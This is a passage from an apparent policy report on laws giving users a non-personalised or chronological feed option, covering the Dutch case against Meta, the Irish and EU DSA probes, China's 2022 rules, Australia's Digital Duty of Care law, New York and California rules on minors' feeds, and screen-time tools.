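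The penalty applied from 1 January to any failure to comply in full or in part. If leaving out 4% of users counted as a partial failure, Meta would have reached the €5 million cap on 19 February, weeks before those users got the change. The judges did not say whether Meta owed anything.

### What has followed

On 21 May 2026, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reconsider the facts. Fabbri expects that a win for Bits of Freedom could influence how the rest of the EU interprets Articles 27 and 38, while a win for Meta might let it bring back the old design.

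For now, only people in the Netherlands have the new controls. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) complains that Meta left everyone else in the EU with the old ones. Meta has argued that European regulators, not national courts, should decide the matter. A single interpretation across the EU has some merit, but the regulators have been slow. The Dutch court ruled 24 days after the summons, whereas the Irish regulator took about 13 months after the complaint to open a formal investigation.

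Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations into Meta on 5 May 2026, one into Facebook and one into Instagram. Its *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) names Articles 27(3) and 25(1) as the main rules at issue. According to The Irish Times' *Instagram and Facebook are being investigated over content recommender systems* (2026), the regulator will assess whether people can easily select and change their feed, and whether the design steers them away from the feed that doesn't use profiling.

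An Irish decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, much more than the Dutch penalty (Carolan, 2026, *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*). Meta denies breaking the law and told the press that it had announced a non-profiling option in 2023 in response to the DSA (Irish Examiner, *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over 'dark patterns'*). But the Dutch case was mainly about how people reach that option and whether it stays on.

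The Commission is also pursuing Meta over personalised recommendations. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breaches the DSA (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)).

In the Netherlands, Bits of Freedom has been checking whether Meta is carrying out the orders. Its director said in March that Meta seemed "to a degree" to be complying. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published by Bits of Freedom in August, one of its advisers wrote that these checks had led the group to use Meta's platforms more in recent months than ever before.

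### How many people use the option

No platform seems to have published how many people use its non-profiling option. The Dutch appeal rulings and the campaigners' complaints contain no figures either. In August 2025, two years after the option became compulsory, the Commission was still looking for contractors to help it find out, among other things, how often users switch.

Without such figures, nobody can say whether Article 38 is a small convenience for enthusiasts or a substantial change in how a country gets its news. If 1% of Facebook's 9.9 million Dutch users chose the chronological feed, that would be 99,000 people. If the share matched the 24% who were using X's chronological feed at the start of the 2023 experiment, it would be almost 2.4 million.

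A low figure would also be hard to interpret while the switch is difficult to find. It could mean that people like the profiled feed, that they don't know about the alternative, or that they gave up after the app reset their choice a few times. Companies have an incentive to favour the first explanation, and campaigners have an incentive to favour the other two.

The Dutch order makes it possible to test whether Meta's old design discouraged people from using the chronological feed. Since January 2026, Meta has run the same apps with a lasting switch in the Netherlands and the old design in neighbouring Belgium. If use of the chronological feed rose sharply among Dutch users but not Belgian ones, the old design was probably discouraging people. If use barely changed, the default and people's own tastes would better explain low use. News coverage of the lawsuit might account for some of a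 rise. Meta could check this by comparing users who got the switch with the 4% who kept the old interface, provided it chose that 4% at random, because both groups could read the same news. Meta presumably has these numbers, and a regulator could ask for them.

### Is a feed without a profile any use?

Reviglio and Fabbri support giving users more control, but they call the usefulness of a completely non-personalised feed "quite debatable". Their doubt is most convincing for TikTok and Reels, where people mainly watch videos by strangers. Without a profile, the app can choose videos based on little besides their overall popularity. Many people who try such a feed will probably find it dull and return to the personalised one.

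This is less of a problem where people have chosen accounts to follow. A platform can stop drawing inferences about its users and still show them what they have asked for. Following feeds work this way, and the X experiment suggests that a fair number of active users like them. A video app could let people pick topics or a language without tracking how long they watch each clip.

Platforms also influence how appealing the alternative is. Instagram's chronological feed was less convenient because people had to leave it to read their messages, and YouTube chose to leave its home page blank. People who reject these versions might still accept a better one.

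Campaigners also value the option as protection. *Meta's non-compliance with Articles 27.3 and 38 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a letter from the research group EU DisinfoLab supporting the Dutch lawsuit, argues that the option lets people shield themselves from outsiders who have learned to exploit recommender systems and from the platform's own marketing. A Following feed keeps out most posts from accounts the user never chose. But on Facebook in 2020, people with a chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so such a feed protects only those who are careful about whom they follow.

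Reviglio and Fabbri would prefer controls between the two extremes. Users could set what percentage of their feed is personalised, or reset their profile while keeping the old one to return to. These controls might suit far more people than an all-or-nothing switch, though Reviglio and Fabbri concede that users may never notice them. The percentage setting would satisfy Article 38 only if it could go down to zero.

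The objection is a good reason to expect modest uptake, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement. The profiled feed remains the default, and people who like it can keep it. Platforms bear most of the cost, since they have to build a decent alternative and may lose some advertising revenue when people use it. If the alternative were as useless as critics fear, that loss would be small, and Meta would have had little reason to keep switching the option off.

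## Duties to offer an off switch in China and Australia

China gave users a legal right to refuse personalised recommendations about a year and a half before the EU's rule took effect. Australia's Parliament passed its own law in November 2026. The Australian government wants platforms to ask every user which feed they want to see first, instead of leaving users to find a setting.

### China's 2022 rules

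China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on recommendation algorithms jointly with three other government bodies, and they came into force on 1 March 2022. Article 17 requires platforms to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendation off. If a platform offers the second, it must stop recommending as soon as the user asks. Platforms must also let users choose or delete the tags used to target them, such as "football fan".

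The first option resembles the EU's and also lets an app keep ranking videos by popularity. But the Chinese duty isn't limited to very large platforms, and the right to delete tags lets users correct a profile without giving up personalisation altogether.

The rules don't specify whether personalisation should be on or off by default. Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and the shopping app Taobao both left it on unless users switched it off in the settings menu.

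Chinese regulators have enforced the rules mostly through campaigns, telling companies to inspect their own algorithms and then checking some of them. One campaign ran through much of 2022. In another, from November 2024 to February 2025, regulators told platforms to vary their recommendations more and to stop forcing people to pick interest tags. Fines under the 2022 rules are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about US$14,000), which is tiny for a large company. China's data protection law, which contains a similar right to refuse, allows far larger fines.

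The rules don't require platforms to publish how many people use the switch, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it matters. There is better evidence on how a shopping app performs without personal data. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues report an experiment, run before the rules took effect, that removed personal data from the home page recommendations of more than half a million Alibaba customers. Clicks on the recommended products fell by about three quarters, and purchases of them by about four fifths. The researchers assigned people to this version, so the result is weak evidence about those who would choose it. But it suggests that many people who tried the switch on a shopping app would find the recommendations much less useful, and that the company would have good reason not to advertise the switch.

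The same Chinese rules require platforms to promote "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. The state therefore still influences what users see after they turn off personalisation.

### From draft to law in Australia

The Australian government published a draft of its Digital Duty of Care law on 8 September 2026. The feed choice is one part of the law, which is mainly about safety. The law requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to protect people from serious harm. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, enforces it.

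*My feed, My Way*, by Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells, proposes that social media platforms notify new and existing users in Australia that they have a choice of feed. People over 16 could then choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations or shows only the friends and creators they follow. Australia already bars younger children from holding accounts on the largest platforms.

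Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but they open on the recommended feed. Under the Australian plan, users would choose which feed appears by default when they open the app. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, promised people "genuine and enduring choice", according to Associated Press' *Australia vows to hold big tech companies to account on social media* (2026). If the final rules deliver that, Australians will have from the start what Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram got only through a court case.

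The Australian Government's draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), was open for comment for only two weeks. The government has no majority in the Senate and the conservative opposition was against the bill, so the government needed the support of the Greens, a small left-wing party. The government and the Greens reached a deal on 24 November. The next day the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43 (McGuirk, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026).

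The draft set a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million. The deal raised it to that amount or 5% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The percentage applies once turnover passes A$2.184 billion, so a court could impose a penalty of up to A$10 billion on a company with a turnover of A$200 billion.

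The Greens also won individuals the right to sue platforms for damages, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). This right will probably help people with serious injuries more than people whose feeds keep resetting, who would struggle to show much loss.

### What the law fixes and what the minister decides

Australia's bill has passed, and the government has announced a 12-month transition. The draft delayed the duty to offer an off switch until a year after royal assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. On that timetable, the duty will not apply before late November 2027.

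The draft also contained little detail about feeds. It required services to provide "user empowerment tools", defined as tools that let people manage how features such as recommendations work for them. A "not interested" button could have met this definition. The draft left the communications minister to specify which services must provide which tools, and the clause on these tools did not mention a notice, a default feed or followed accounts.

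Parliament kept this arrangement, and the government is now consulting on the minister's rules. The table separates the two layers.

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Must a service provide the tools the minister specifies? | The law: yes |
| What is the maximum penalty? | The law: A$109.2 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is greater |
| Which services must offer a choice of feed? | The minister's rules |
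| What must the notice say, and when must it appear? | The minister's rules |
| What happens to people who ignore it? | The minister's rules |
| How long does a choice last, and on which devices? | The minister's rules |
| Does it cover short videos, comments and suggested accounts? | The minister's rules |
| In what order do posts from followed accounts appear? | The minister's rules, or the platform if they are silent |

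Most of these questions have already caused problems in Europe. Rules that only required platforms to offer a feed of followed accounts would allow Facebook's old design, in which Reels had no alternative and people's choices were reset at every restart.

The definition of a recommender will need care too. In the draft, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with the user's account. That presumably includes the list of accounts the user follows, so the definition, read literally, would cover a Following feed as well as TikTok's For You page. If platforms had to let people switch off recommender features, users who did so could be left with nothing to look at. The EU avoids this problem because its test is whether the feed depends on profiling.

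It makes sense to leave such details to rules because apps change faster than laws, and a law that names today's menus and tabs might be useless in three years. But this also means that a future minister could weaken the choice without passing a new law. The draft required the minister to seek the eSafety Commissioner's advice before using several of the new powers, but not before using the power over feed tools.

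Anika Wells, the communications minister, said that the Senate could disallow any rule she made (Rintoul, in *Social media laws*). This power is of limited use to anyone who wants a stronger feed choice, because striking down a weak rule would leave users with no rule until the minister wrote another.

### Followed accounts in any order

Rintoul wrote that the alternative feed would show posts in chronological order, and AAP's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026) called it "algorithm-less". In its announcement, the government said that people can see the friends and creators they follow, but it did not specify how the platform would rank their posts.

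The invented feed at the start of this report shows the difference. Limiting it to followed accounts removes the stranger's political jibe, leaving the friend's holiday photo, which scores 0.76 under X's older weights, and the local newspaper's report, which scores 0.21. Ranking by engagement would put the photo first, while chronological order would put the newspaper's report first because it is newer.

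A ranked feed of followed accounts might suit many people. Someone who follows 800 accounts can't read everything, and ranking stops accounts that post every ten minutes from crowding out a close friend who posts once a month. But the platform would still need a profile of each person to predict what they will like, and it could still favour the friends' posts that provoked the most replies. The feed would therefore satisfy people who want to avoid strangers' posts but only partly satisfy people who object to engagement optimisation.

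The results of earlier trials on Facebook, Instagram and X also wouldn't fully apply, because those trials tested feeds in time order. A ranked feed of followed accounts might not cut the time people spend on an app by as much.

The simplest solution would be to require platforms to offer a chronological option within the followed feed. They could still offer a ranked version beside it, which people with long follow lists could choose.

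### Opt-out against opt-in

The main dispute over the feed choice was whether algorithmic recommendations should be on by default. Teach Us Consent, which campaigns for better education about sexual consent, had started a campaign called Fix Our Feeds to get platforms to leave recommendations off until a user turned them on.

Eight independent members of Parliament backed the campaign in a letter to Wells (Independent Members of Parliament, 2025). They argued that recommendations were spreading misogyny and extremism, particularly among young men, and that adults needed protection as well as children. Under their proposal, social media would go back to showing posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Platforms could keep a "discover" page, but it would show what was broadly popular instead of what suited each user's past behaviour.

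That discover page would not profile users but would still select content by engagement, like the page of most-watched videos that EDRi suggested for YouTube. The proposal would probably do more to stop individual users from being led towards increasingly extreme material than to make popular content calmer.

The Greens' position was less consistent than the debate in September suggested. In March the party announced a Fix Our Feeds bill in its press release *US verdict shows urgent need for new Digital Duty of Care laws* (2026), whose full title called for "opt-out rules". Its release *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails* said the bill would let users "switch off the algorithmic feed", which also sounds like an opt-out. By the time the government published its draft, the party wanted recommendations off by default. It then voted for a law without that requirement,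 having won higher penalties and the right to sue.

Wells defended the government's approach by pointing out that many people like their recommendations. "A lot of Australians will want to choose the algorithm", she said, according to Nukta's *Australia introduces digital duty of care bill to let users opt out*. She thought platforms should offer the choice and then respect it. The American study by Milli and colleagues gives some support to her view that many people like recommendations, since its participants slightly preferred Twitter's ranked posts overall, though not the political ones.

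But people who like recommendations could also turn them on under an opt-in rule. The two sides disagreed about who should lose out when people don't change the default. An opt-out rule leaves people on the ranked feed if they would prefer a quieter one but never get round to choosing it. Under an opt-in rule, people who would enjoy recommendations may spend months with a dull feed because they don't know what they're missing. This second group might well be larger, but its members can fix the problem more easily because platforms have a strong incentive to show them the setting.

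Most of the experts in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) favoured the opt-in. In *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* (Wilkes, 2026), Dali Kaafar, a cybersecurity professor at Macquarie University, called an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea" because most people would never find the switch. He also warned that a platform would keep collecting data about people who had turned recommendations off.

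His first reason applies better to China's switches than to the Australian plan, which would present users with the choice. His second reason is stronger, because under the plan as the government describes it, a platform could still keep a detailed profile of someone on the followed feed and use it for advertising, or have it ready if they switch back. An opt-in rule would not necessarily prevent this either. Preventing it would take a limit on data collection, or at least something like China's right to delete tags.

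Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media* notes that the Australian government did not label the system either opt-in or opt-out. The government said instead that people could "opt in" to recommendations or "opt out" of them. This is a fair description of a prompt that people must answer. If they can ignore the prompt and keep scrolling through recommendations, the system is an opt-out.

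### The censorship objection

The opposition objected mainly to other parts of the law. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party argued that the draft gave politicians too much power over lawful speech and did too little to protect journalism. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the final bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador predicted that vague definitions of harm and fines of up to 5% of global revenue would together push platforms to remove lawful posts.

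The government changed the bill in response to some of this. The September draft let the minister add new categories of harmful material by issuing a rule. AAP reported in October that Wells had given up that power, so a new category would need an act of Parliament. She also said that the eSafety Commissioner, who is independent of her office, would decide whether a platform had broken the law. After the vote she defended the clause on hostility towards women, saying it was "not about disagreeing with feminism or about expressing an opinion" (So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

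These answers don't refute the ambassador's point. A platform that faces a huge fine for leaving up too much, but none for removing too much, has a reason to remove borderline posts, whoever defines the harm. Deborah Youdell, an education professor at Macquarie, dismissed the talk of censorship as "dog-whistle politics" on the grounds that the law returns choice to users. Her argument is a good defence of the feed choice but not of the rules on harmful material.

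The objection hardly applies to the feed choice, which removes no posts and lets each person decide. Some political accounts would lose reach if many people stopped seeing recommendations, but nobody has a right to appear in a stranger's feed. A future government that shared Taylor's worries could repeal the duty of care and keep the feed choice. But he promised to repeal the whole law, so the feed choice could disappear within a year or so of taking effect.

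### What a prompt changes

A setting in a menu reaches only people who know it exists, want it enough to look for it and manage to find it. A prompt shows the option to every user, so they don't have to know about it already or search for it. This could make a large difference, because many users don't know what their existing controls are for.

Uptake depends partly on what happens to users who don't answer the notice. In an invented example, 30% of users choose a feed of followed accounts, 40% choose recommendations and 30% close the notice without reading it. If closing it leaves recommendations on, 30% of users end up on the followed feed, compared with 60% if closing it turns them off. Because this default could double uptake, it may be the most important line in the minister's rules. A third option is to block access to the app until the user chooses, although people in a hurry might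 then press whichever button comes first.

Platforms could also influence users' answers by making one button bright and the other grey, calling the feeds "Made for you" and "Limited", or adding a warning like the one YouTube shows to people who pause their history. The rules could require neutral wording and equally prominent buttons, and the regulator could ask platforms for the results of any tests they ran on different versions.

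The timing of the notice is a separate problem. New users follow nobody, so a feed of followed accounts would be empty, and most would sensibly choose recommendations. If the app never asked them again, they would have made their only choice when the other feed was least useful. Existing users do follow accounts, but years of recommendations have influenced which ones. It might be better to ask new users after a month or two, when both feeds have something in them.

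Wells said that people could make the choice "over and over". This is welcome if it means that they can change their minds whenever they like, but less so if it lets platforms keep asking people who have already refused. If a monthly reminder persuaded 5% of those on the followed feed to switch back each time, 54% would still be there after a year (0.95 to the power of 12). The Australian rules could prevent the "choice fatigue" that concerned the Dutch court by allowing reminders only at long intervals, and on the same terms for users of both feeds.

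A prompt would also produce better evidence than Europe or China has, because low use of a hidden switch is harder to interpret. If nearly everyone in Australia saw a clear, neutral question and only 5% chose a feed of accounts they follow, it would be hard to argue that the rest didn't know about the option. To get this evidence, the government would have to make platforms publish how many people saw the notice, how many chose each feed and how many still had that feed months later. The minister could add this requirement to the rules before the first notice goes out.

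## Non-personalised feeds by default for minors in New York and California

Unlike Australia's Parliament, New York and California have adopted laws that make platforms leave personalised recommendations off by default for people under 18. A platform must give minors a feed that does not depend on their personal data unless a parent consents. Neither law had fully taken effect by early December 2026, and technology companies are challenging both in court.

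### What counts as an addictive feed

The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023), which became law in 2024, defines an "addictive feed" as one that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based even partly on information associated with the viewer or their device. California's SB 976, also from 2024, has an almost identical definition, given in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*. Neither law tests whether a feed is addictive or whether it ranks posts by engagement.

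Like the definition in Australia's draft, this one would cover a Following feed if read alone. New York avoids the problem with a list of exceptions, of which these are the main ones:

| What a platform may still show a minor | Condition |
|---|---|
| Search results | They respond only to that particular search |
| Posts from accounts, pages and groups the minor follows | The platform does not use other information about the minor to rank them |
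| More or less of a particular account, page or group the minor follows | The minor expressly asked for it |
| The next item in a series | It comes from the same source |
| Posts chosen using temporary information | The information does not stay linked to the minor or concern their past activity |

Under the condition on followed accounts, a platform may show a 15-year-old their friends' posts in time order, but it may not rank those posts by predicting what that teenager will do. Australia left that question to its minister. As in the EU, the platform may still rank posts by overall popularity.

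New York's exceptions cover few stated preferences. A teenager can ask for more from a footballer they follow, but a saved request for "more football" does not clearly fit any exception, because it does not specify an account, page or group and it stays linked to the user. If no exception applies, a tool like Bonsai, in which people describe the feed they want, would need parental consent even if it ignored their behaviour.

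California's seven exceptions likewise cover searches, followed accounts and explicit requests. New York's act applies only where an addictive feed is a significant part of the service, and the state's final rules set the threshold at 20% of users' time, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). The act also forbids platforms from degrading the rest of the service for users who can't have the personalised feed. Dutch users who had to leave Instagram's chronological feed to read their messages had no such explicit protection.

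### Dates and notifications

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the feed rule | 25 January 2027 | Already covers users the platform knows are minors; from 1 January 2027 covers everyone it has not reasonably determined to be an adult |
| Detailed rules on age checks and consent | Final since 28 July 2026 | Proposed on 15 May 2026 and not yet final on 24 November |
| Notifications that need a parent's consent | Midnight to 6 am Eastern time, if they concern an addictive feed | Midnight to 6 am, and 8 am to 3 pm on weekdays from September to May, in local time |

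Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026) confirms New York's dates. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the attorney general cannot sue until 180 days later, in late July. The maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation. If a court counted each child as a separate violation, a platform that gave 100,000 children an addictive feed could owe up to $500 million.

California may miss its own deadline for finishing the rules. In late November, the California Department of Justice's status page, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), still listed them as under review. Another state office then has 30 working days to check them, and fewer than that remained in the year, though the office could finish sooner. Platforms must start determining users' ages on 1 January whether or not the rules are ready, so they may have to begin before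 they know exactly what the state will accept.

The status of California's notification limits is also unclear. A federal court blocked them in 2024 and the state did not appeal that part of the decision, but the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) still lists them among the duties that begin in January.

California has since passed a stricter law for younger children, AB 1709. According to Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported it, the law bars platforms from giving users under 16 personalised feeds or autoplay but still lets those users have accounts. Parents would apparently no longer be able to consent to personalised feeds for children in that age group.

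### How platforms would check ages

A platform that has to treat minors differently must check adults' ages too. In New York, people who say they are over 17 may have to show government identification, submit to an image or video check, or let the platform cross-check their email address and phone number, as PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026) reports. The act requires the state to approve at least one method that either does not rely solely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the platform. Platforms must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

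California's proposed rules would let platforms choose their methods, provided they can measure their accuracy. Platforms would have to publish a report on their checks and let users appeal against mistakes. They would also have to apply the result everywhere, so that a teenager identified in the app could not get the personalised feed back on the website.

Many Californians may not need a separate age check for each app, because from January 2027 another state law requires operating systems to send apps the user's age bracket. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that a platform can rely on a signal that a user is an adult unless the platform has clear and convincing information to the contrary. The operating system still has to learn the user's age.

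The states also treat users of uncertain age differently. Under New York's act, if a platform carries out a compliant age check and does not find that a user is a minor, it presumes the user is an adult. California requires the platform to reasonably determine that the user is an adult, so an inconclusive check would leave them on the non-personalised feed.

### Whether ranking is speech

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued California in November 2024. It mainly argued that platforms' recommendations are a form of speech, so restricting them violates the First Amendment. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), NetChoice also argued that the law would impair adults' access to speech.

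A few months earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court had treated a platform's feed as expression when the platform applies its own standards about what content belongs there. But it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". Such a feed might put cookery videos first because a user watches them to the end, even if the company has no view on cookery.

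The district court relied on this distinction. It doubted that an algorithm responding only to behaviour is expressive, and it had too little evidence to tell how many of the feeds covered by SB 976 worked that way. It therefore refused to block the feed rule. On appeal, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel upheld most of the decision in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson.

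| Part of the California law | District court, 2024 | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalised feed without consent | Left in force | Left in force |
| Age checks from 2027 | Too early to decide | Too early to decide |
| Like counts hidden by default | Left in force | Blocked |
| Minors' accounts private by default | Left in force | Left in force |
| Limits on notifications | Blocked | Not appealed |
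| Annual figures on minors and consents | Blocked | Not appealed |

NetChoice lost on the feed rule for two reasons, neither of which settles whether ranking is speech. To have the rule struck down for everyone, it had to show that the rule's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its constitutional ones, which required evidence about feeds across the internet. To protect only its members, it needed evidence about how each member's algorithm worked, and the courts held that the companies would have to take part in the case themselves. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) welcomed the ruling, but the court had only refused to block the rule while the case continued.

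The like-count rule failed because the judges thought it singled out one kind of content, feedback on posts. That triggered strict scrutiny, under which a state must use the least restrictive means to achieve its aim. The judges applied a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, to the rule on private accounts. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the Eleventh Circuit also used intermediate scrutiny for Florida's law on addictive features. A feed rule could therefore survive even if ranking counts as speech, provided courts regard the rule as content-neutral.

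Real feeds don't fit neatly into either of the Supreme Court's categories. X's ranking responds to each viewer's behaviour, but X also chooses the weights and filters, and a company could describe those choices as editorial judgement. California could answer that its law restricts only the use of a minor's data and leaves the company free to apply the same standards to everyone. That seems the state's better argument, because a court could accept it without finding that X's ranking expresses nothing.

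Google, Meta and TikTok have since challenged the feed rule in court with evidence about their own feeds. Google and Meta filed separate suits on 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google and Meta sue California over social media age restrictions law*. These cases could produce a ruling on personalised ranking, which NetChoice's case did not.

NetChoice has also asked a federal judge to block New York's feed rule and its limits on overnight notifications before they take effect, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind courts in New York, so the two states could end up with different results.

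### Age checks on adults

NetChoice's most persuasive policy objection, made in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, is that every user would have to hand over identifying data. Some adults, whom the laws aren't meant to protect, have good reason to avoid this. For example, someone may be posting anonymously about an abusive partner.

Supporters reply that the checks need not be so intrusive. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, praised California's proposed rules for protecting both privacy and speech. The district court noted that some tools can estimate age in the background without asking the user for anything. With these tools, people would not have to show identification, but a platform would have to analyse everyone's data to identify the users whose data it may not use for recommendations.

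An adult who refuses an age check would also lose fairly little, and much less than if they were shut out of the site. They would keep their account, could still search for any post, and would get the same kind of feed as a minor. The change would still matter to someone who relies on recommendations to find an audience or a community.

### The loss of useful filtering

Personalised ranking can keep teenagers scrolling, but it can also protect them. If a girl recovering from an eating disorder presses "not interested" on a diet video, a personalised feed can show her fewer videos like it. Under New York's act, the platform could hide that video or block its author at her request, but could not use her reaction to predict which other videos would upset her.

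Platforms may still remove harmful posts or rank them lower for everybody, and New York's act explicitly protects good-faith moderation. California's default-feed setting also lets a platform consider a user's age or status as a minor, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*. A company could therefore keep diet videos out of every teenager's feed. That would help the girl in this example without profiling her, but it is less precise than personalised filtering and depends on the company choosing to build it.

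Both sides can cite the 2020 Facebook experiment, in which the chronological feed showed users more content from untrustworthy sources but fewer slurs. The experiment did not include minors, though, and none of the feed-switching experiments established New York's claim that personalised feeds have harmed young people's mental health.

### Parental consent as a gate

A parent might approve the personalised feed to end an argument, without learning much about it. A teenager might also get an older friend to pose as a parent. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, urged California to consider the problems that companies and families already have with parental consent under the federal law on data about children under 13. A more demanding consent process would deter fraud, but it would also keep some parents who had decided to consent from completing it.

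Under California's proposal, a platform would need a minor's permission before contacting a parent for consent, and either of them could withdraw consent later. This protects teenagers who don't want a parent to know which features they have requested, but some parents who would have consented will never be asked.

Parents already have tools to control what their children see, as NetChoice argues, but under the new laws a child whose parents do nothing gets the non-personalised feed. Even a weak parental-consent requirement could therefore change what many teenagers see, because switching to a personalised feed takes some effort from both the teenager and a parent.

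### What would show whether the default works

California's notice doesn't estimate how many parents will consent. It puts the average first-year cost for operators with the largest possible user base at $82,707 for age checks and $4,008 for parental consent. The lower figure for consent could mean that the department expects few consent requests or expects each one to be cheap.

According to FPF, SB 976 requires platforms to disclose each year how many minors use them and how many have parental consent on file. These disclosures were meant to provide better figures, but the district court blocked this provision and one other.

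Even those figures would miss children whom the platform mistakes for adults. The full share of minors with a personalised feed is

m + (1 − m) × a × c

where m is the share whom the age check misses, a is the share of the rest who agree to ask a parent, and c is the share of those parents who consent. In an invented example, the check misses 15% of minors, 40% of the others ask, and half of their parents agree. The total is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. The platform would report that 20% of its known minors had consent, while 32% of all minors actually had the personalised feed. Nearly half of those would have it because the age check failed.

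To separate these causes, platforms would need to publish how many minors asked, how many parents answered and how many agreed, along with independent tests of their age checks.

To measure the effect on teenagers' lives, researchers would need to compare teenagers in these states with similar teenagers in a state without such a law. They could track total screen time, use after midnight and well-being from before January 2027 until well after the change. They would need to follow people across apps, since a teenager bored by a chronological Instagram might move to a service that the law doesn't cover. Because enforcement in New York starts late, results from the first six months could also understate the law's effect once platforms face penalties.

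## Screen-time limits and switches for addictive features

Some tools try to limit how long people spend on a feed without changing its ranking. Phone makers and platforms offer daily limits and break reminders, and independent developers make apps that add a delay before other apps open. Users can also switch off features that prolong a session, such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. These tools can work well for people who seek them out, but internal documents from TikTok and Meta show that hardly anyone turns on the platforms' own versions. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require services to offer more of these switches.

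### How the tools work

A daily limit counts the minutes someone spends in an app. When they reach the limit, Apple's Screen Time covers the app with a notice, which an adult can usually dismiss by tapping "Ignore Limit". Break reminders interrupt people after a long stretch of use. TikTok's is a video that encourages them to stop scrolling for a while.

A delay app interrupts users before they open another app. Users of one sec choose the apps they open too often. Each time they tap one of these, one sec shows a short breathing exercise, then shows how many times they have recently tried to open the app and lets them choose whether to continue.

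Switches for autoplay and endless scrolling bring back natural stopping points, such as the end of a video or page. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model of scrolling, this would lower p, the chance that a user moves to the next item on impulse. If q, the chance after each item that the next is still worth seeing, is 0.9, cutting p from 0.9 to 0.5 would shorten the average session from 19 items to 11, and the eight lost items would have had no value to the user. A daily limit is cruder because it also cuts off things people are glad to be watching.

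### Trials with people who wanted to cut down

*Directing Smartphone Use Through the Self-Nudge App one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users of the app for six weeks. When one sec interrupted them as they tried to open another app, they gave up 36% of the time. By the end of the study, they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. The researchers put the combined fall in app openings at 57%.

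That is a large effect, but the study compared users with their own first week and had no control group. People often install such an app when their phone use is unusually high, so their use might have fallen somewhat anyway. The study measured app openings, so it doesn't show that time spent on apps fell by 57%. Riedel developed the app, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

The team also ran an online experiment with 500 people to find out which parts of the design mattered. The delay and the chance to back out both reduced use, but a message asking people to reflect did not.

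The best evidence on daily limits comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). In spring 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their phone use. The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so people couldn't raise a limit when they ran out of time.

Participants who were offered limits, but not paid to set them, spent an average of 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) than the others on social media, YouTube and web browsers over 12 weeks. This average includes people who never used the limits.

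A separate random group was paid to cut down over three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The researchers concluded that social media is habit-forming and that a temporary break can weaken the habit. Using an economic model, they attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. That estimate depends much more on the model's assumptions than the 22-minute figure does.

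Zimmermann and Sobolev (2023), in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, asked some of their 112 participants to commit to time limits and others to turn their phone screens grey. The grey screens reduced phone use immediately, while the limits had a smaller and more gradual effect. Neither improved well-being or academic performance in the short term.

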